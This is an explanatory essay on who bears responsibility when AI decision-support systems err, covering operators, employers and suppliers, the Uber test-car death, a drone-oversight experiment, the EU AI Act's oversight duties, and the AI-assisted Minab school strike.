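| Operator | The check, and the advice given to the supervisor | What the screen showed, and what a telephone call would have revealed | Retraining, discipline or dismissal; prosecution only in extreme cases |
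| Supervisor | The approval, and who sat at which desk | The operator's account and the same screen | The same, plus charges for neglect of duty in a military centre |
| Employer | Staffing, training, the choice of assistant and the rules for overriding it | How often the assistant had erred, and what staff had complained about | Regulators' fines and claims for damages |
| Supplier | What the assistant calculates, shows and leaves out | Its own tests, and faults reported by other customers | The contract, product liability law and lost business |

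Operators know the most about the case in front of them but have the least information about how often such cases occur. If the assistant mishandles old readings in one warning out of 20,000, an operator who receives 96 warnings a shift will meet the fault about once a year. A supplier with 50 customers, each running one desk around the clock at the same rate, could learn of more than 250 cases a year if the customers report them. So it is hardly fair to blame the operator for not knowing about the fault, though it may be fair to blame them for not telephoning the substation.

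Legal liability often falls on a company rather than on the individual. In most countries an employer must pay for injuries its staff carelessly cause at work, so someone hurt in the blackout would normally claim against the grid company. The company could then try to recover the money from the supplier if their contract allows it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People who are injured or whose property is damaged can therefore claim from the software's maker without proving negligence, though they must still show that the software was defective.

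### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that it would be fair to blame any of the four. Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He starts from the common view that people deserve blame for harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. A program that learns from data can behave in ways that its developers did not specify and cannot predict, and its operators can predict even less. If that behaviour causes harm, neither group meets both conditions. Blaming the program is pointless, because it cannot feel regret or suffer punishment. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that using them would be wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death.

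The step about foresight is the weak one, because a grid company can predict that some warnings will be wrong, even if it can't predict which, and can estimate how many through testing. Similarly, a bus company has to answer for its buses' brakes and its drivers' hours even though it can't predict which buses will crash.

The argument is also weaker for an assistant that only advises, since a person approves each action. But there can be a gap in responsibility even without a learning machine, if many people each contribute a little. The technician who put off dealing with the meter, the manager who left the shift one operator short and the designer who made operators click to see how old the readings were may each have made a defensible choice. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands.

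### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, fears the opposite outcome, in which one person bears too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator can absorb the blame for an accident, and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what the system did.

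Operators are especially exposed to blame when their job is to take over in an emergency. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, quotes Elish's view that people do badly when they have to "jump into an emergency situation at the last minute". The army board expected that kind of intervention when it wanted to reprimand an officer for not aborting the second Patriot missile in flight.

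Misplaced blame is unfair to the operator and leaves the fault uncorrected. If the grid company dismisses the operator but keeps the same screen, the replacement will have the same trouble noticing that a reading is old.

### Responsibility by rank and contract

Armies and employers can reply that they settled these questions long before AI. Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian military doctrine, which lists responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability as the five elements of command. Decision-making and leadership are activities, while the other three are things a commander holds. On a natural reading, a commander can let a subordinate or software make a choice and still be accountable for it. Civilian employers are in a similar position when they have to pay for their employees' mistakes.

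This reply closes part of the gap, because a commander's post can carry a duty to explain and compensate without proof that the commander foresaw the particular error. But having that duty doesn't show that the commander deserves moral blame, and the duty has little effect if nobody enforces it.

### One fatal crash, three explanations

Few cases involving AI assistants in operations centres have gone through the courts. Self-driving test cars divide the work in a similar way, with software driving and a person watching, and the criminal case over one fatal crash is complete.

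In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. According to EDPS, the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. US accident investigators found that this distraction kept the driver from acting in time, and that Uber's design did too little to keep drivers attentive. In their final report, they also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

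Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The responsibility gap explains little here, because the driver and Uber both deserved blame. Nobody had foreseen the exact misclassification, but the driver knew that the job was to watch the road, and Uber should have known that people stop watching when little happens.

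The moral crumple zone describes the criminal case well, because only the driver was convicted. Elish's idea explains how the blame was shared, but it doesn't make the driver innocent, since a company can design a job badly and still employ someone who does it carelessly.

Holding Uber responsible as the employer led it to pay compensation, but did less to explain the crash. The terms of the settlement were confidential, and the public learned about the brakes and the missing second crew member from independent investigators. Uber was also the developer. In most operations centres, the employer and the developer are separate organisations, and each can blame the other.

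### Do fewer options make people feel less responsible?

Elish focuses on how others blame the operator. Operators' views of their own responsibility matter too, because someone who feels no responsibility for a decision may take less care over it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how these views change when software restricts what an overseer can do.

The analysis covered 274 people recruited online, who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second flight videos. During each flight, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving one group with a single option and the others with two, four or all six.

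For the first nine flights, the correct action was always among those left. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one. They then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Own responsibility | Lower with one option than with two, four or six; no difference among those three |
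| Developer's responsibility | No significant difference between groups |
| AI's responsibility | A small difference between one option and six |
| Correct decisions in the first nine flights | More with one option; no difference among the other groups |
| Time to decide | Shorter with one option; no difference among the other groups |

The number of options had a large effect on people's sense of their own responsibility. The published test statistic implies that it accounted for about 36% of the variation in their ranked ratings of their own responsibility, compared with about 4% for their ratings of the AI's. The paper's abstract reports no change in how people judged the AI, which doesn't match the result in the table.

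Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in their experiment, removing options improved decisions only when no choice was left. A centre therefore can't count on the same design to produce both better decisions and overseers who feel responsible.

An operator at level 5 of the automation scale, who can only approve or reject one suggestion, is in much the same position as the one-option group. Rejecting a suggestion couldn't save the drone, so it was rarely useful to the participants, who did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. On the grid, rejection is a real option if the operator still has time to arrange something else.

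The ratings behind the main result are ambiguous because the statement about "the crash" didn't specify which one. People with several options made more mistakes in the first nine flights, so many had probably crashed drones through their own choices, while those with one option had mostly seen only the unavoidable crash at the end. Some of the difference in ratings may reflect which crashes people had seen.

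If people were thinking of the last flight, the result is more troubling, because those with several options felt more responsible for a crash that none of their options could have prevented. An employer could then make staff feel responsible by adding buttons that have no effect. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone was at risk. The experiment measured how responsible they felt, not how much blame a manager or court would assign them. The questions covered only the overseer, the AI and its developer, so the results can't show whether participants would have blamed an employer that left them with one button.

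### What the AI Act asks of suppliers and employers

The EU's AI Act splits the duty of oversight between the supplier and the employer. Under Article 14, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
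- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. In an operations centre, the deployer is usually the employer.

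Together, the two articles help to identify who is responsible for a failure. If the 14:02 screen had no way to show the age of a reading, the supplier may have broken Article 14. If the age was visible but the grid company forbade operators to reject a recommendation, the company would have broken Article 26(2). If the operator could see the age, knew what it meant and was free to reject the recommendation, but ignored the age, the case would mainly be a matter of workplace discipline.

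The penalties follow the same division. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a city's ambulance service may avoid a fine that a private one would have to pay. The Act is evidently meant to regulate organisations. It provides no fine for an employee merely for overseeing a system badly, though the employer can still discipline that person under its own rules.

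Neither article specifies how much time an overseer needs. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in 20 seconds, or that the "necessary support" includes enough colleagues to share the work. No court can test either argument until the postponed duties apply. Awareness of automation bias will also be hard to enforce, because a supplier could add a sentence about it to the manual without changing the screen.

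### When a reviewer protects the organisation

The EDPS warns that adding a human should not "serve as a means to deflect accountability for the system's decisions". Its paper does not interpret the law, but its examples show how an organisation can keep a reviewer and still make the review almost worthless.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to people on welfare. Many staff sent the notices without properly reviewing them, under targets that rewarded the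 number of notices over their accuracy.

In both cases an outsider could have found an employee's name beside a wrong decision, but the people who set the targets or banned the changes had more control over the error rate than that employee did.

Operators may also follow advice they doubt because they fear the consequences of rejecting it if it proves right. Suppose an operator estimates that the advice has a probability *q* of being wrong, and faces a penalty *F* for following wrong advice and a penalty *R* for rejecting right advice. An operator who considers only the penalties will reject the advice when *q* × *F* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *R*, or equivalently when *q* is greater than *R* ÷ (*R* + *F*).

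If managers punish wrongly accepting advice and wrongly rejecting it equally, an operator trying to avoid punishment will reject any advice that is more likely wrong than right. If they punish a wrong rejection three times as heavily, because "the computer told you", the operator will reject advice only when more than 75% sure that it is wrong. A centre could remove this pressure to accept advice by judging both kinds of mistake by the harm they caused and by what the operator could have known.

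For systems whose recommendations people rely on heavily, EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, under which the organisation treats the system as if it were acting on its own. The organisation then couldn't use an employee's click as proof of safety, and would have to test and monitor the system as though no one would catch its mistakes.

### Minab: did a person make the final call?

Much of the argument over the school in Minab has been about whether a person or a machine chose it as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether the Maven Smart System had helped to identify it, and 46 Democratic senators sent a similar request, according to Air Force Times.

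Retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting for the Minab strike but that a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports this as his own assessment. It also summarises a Bloomberg investigation, in which people involved in the military's internal review said that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, using records that still labelled it a Revolutionary Guard facility. They also said that some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in the recommendations.

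This goes further than the account officials gave The New York Times in March but doesn't contradict it, since trusting a recommendation based on a false label is also human error. Bloomberg's sources are unnamed too, and EconoTimes repeats their claims second-hand.

A person almost certainly gave the final order, because Maven is designed for a user to do so, but that is little help in deciding who should answer for the mistake. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop is no solution if that person has no real chance to question the recommendation. It is more useful to ask who could have discovered that the building was a school and who made that discovery less likely.

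Reviewers could have discovered it with a web search, though nobody has publicly established how much time they had or what instructions they were given. Commanders controlled the pace and reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He was criticising their strategy, but these leaders also decided how many targets their staff had to process.

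The Pentagon had left its databases unconnected for years. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also found that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. It linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their role. If so, officials who may never have seen a target list share responsibility.

### "That's not our role"

Palantir, which supplies Maven, places responsibility with its customer. In a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline, Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir's UK and European business, said responsibility for how the military uses Maven's output must remain "with the military organisation". When asked what would happen if commanders under time pressure ordered officers to rubber-stamp that output, he replied that the customers decide who gets to make which decision and that this is "not our role".

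Palantir has a fair point about policy. It can't order a general to allow another hour for checking, and few people would want a software firm to be able to veto military operations. There is also no public evidence that Palantir maintained the database entry for the school.

But a supplier's own decisions influence whether the age of the evidence appears beside a target, how the software ranks sites with old data, and how many clicks separate a recommendation from an order. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports from conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026 that parts of the platform can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system makes the remaining connection from sensor to weapon. A company that can build this can also design a screen that slows approval when the evidence is old.

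Palantir has been more willing to share the credit. Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes the company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, predicting that people would remember the Iran campaign as the first large operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" with AI. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) also expressed concern for "how and where our products are used". If the software made the campaign more productive, the company should at least have to explain how the software handled a false label.

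American law gives the supplier some protection. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, a military contractor has generally not been liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A court might therefore need to know what Palantir told the Pentagon about old data, and that correspondence is not public.

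The Pentagon, as the customer, has not named anyone either. When the BBC asked who would be held responsible if something went wrong with such systems, it declined to comment, citing operational security. *Not our role* (Gülen, 2026) reports that under a memo of 9 March, less than two weeks after the strike, responsibility for managing Maven was to move within 30 days from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. The agency would still have to explain the system's condition on 28 February, although the new office can answer for repairs.

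### What the UN mission found

A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes on 28 February, one of them on the school. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That conclusion rules out one defence, that a missile meant for the naval base went astray.

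Reports of the finding name two different crimes. Associated Press quotes a UN statement about "launching indiscriminate attacks", while EconoTimes reports that the mission described the school strike as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The phrases may refer to different strikes, since the other strike, in Lamerd, scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes. Central Command denies responsibility for that strike.

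The report is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The State Department said it gave them no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the council, which it accuses of bias.

The finding also leaves open which individuals could be guilty. Prosecutors normally have to prove some form of intent or recklessness, and an officer can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school. An officer who honestly trusted the label might not be guilty of a war crime. The people who let the label go out of date might have been careless without committing a crime. The law could therefore leave a responsibility gap for individuals, which would exist even if Maven had played no part.

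The state's duties are broader. The law of war requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to verify a target, and a government can breach that duty through a failure of its whole system. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement published two weeks after the strike, called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take those precautions. Families would still struggle to win compensation in American courts, because the US government has kept its immunity from claims over wartime combat and over injuries abroad.

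The US government can choose to pay compensation and discipline its staff, as it did after bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. It paid $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries and $28 million for the damage to the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. This supports the view that existing institutions can assign responsibility above the operator, though the heaviest individual penalty went to a mid-level employee.

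### An inquiry in the hands of its subject

In the Minab case, there will be no comparable decision for the public to judge until the Pentagon releases its report. The Pentagon assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, which should have made it more independent. But lawmakers say that Central Command, whose strike was under investigation, has held on to the report since the general submitted a first version in April, according to KEYT.

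Representative Jason Crow asked on 13 October for the status of the inquiry and a release date. The Pentagon had announced no date by 23 October. The elections that had reportedly delayed publication took place on 3 November, but the report still appears to be unpublished.

The internal watchdog at the Pentagon, whose newer title is the Department of War (DoW), began a separate review in the summer. DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a notice dated 29 June, announces a check on the recommendations that remain open from five earlier reports. One of these reports covers the governance and purchase of AI, and another is a classified evaluation of how the geospatial agency had integrated Maven.

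The evaluation of Maven is dated 10 February 2026, 18 days before the strike. Any warning in it about old data or weak checks would be important evidence of what the Pentagon knew, but the notice contains no findings and doesn't mention Minab. Two of the other reports are about quantum technology, so the follow-up is a check on unfinished work across several programmes and cannot replace the inquiry into the school.

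Hudson proposes that Congress make some of this automatic. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of what the system did. A bill already in the House would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that materially influences the choice of targets. That could bring Maven more clearly under the policy, but the bill would not require a suspension after such harm.

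Suspending the software has drawbacks. Staff who have come to depend on it may make more mistakes without it, and an enemy could fake evidence of a massacre to have it switched off. If a command decided what counted as credible evidence, the rule would also give it a reason to play down civilian deaths. Someone outside the chain of command, such as the inspector general, would therefore have to make that decision, with access to the logs from the first day.
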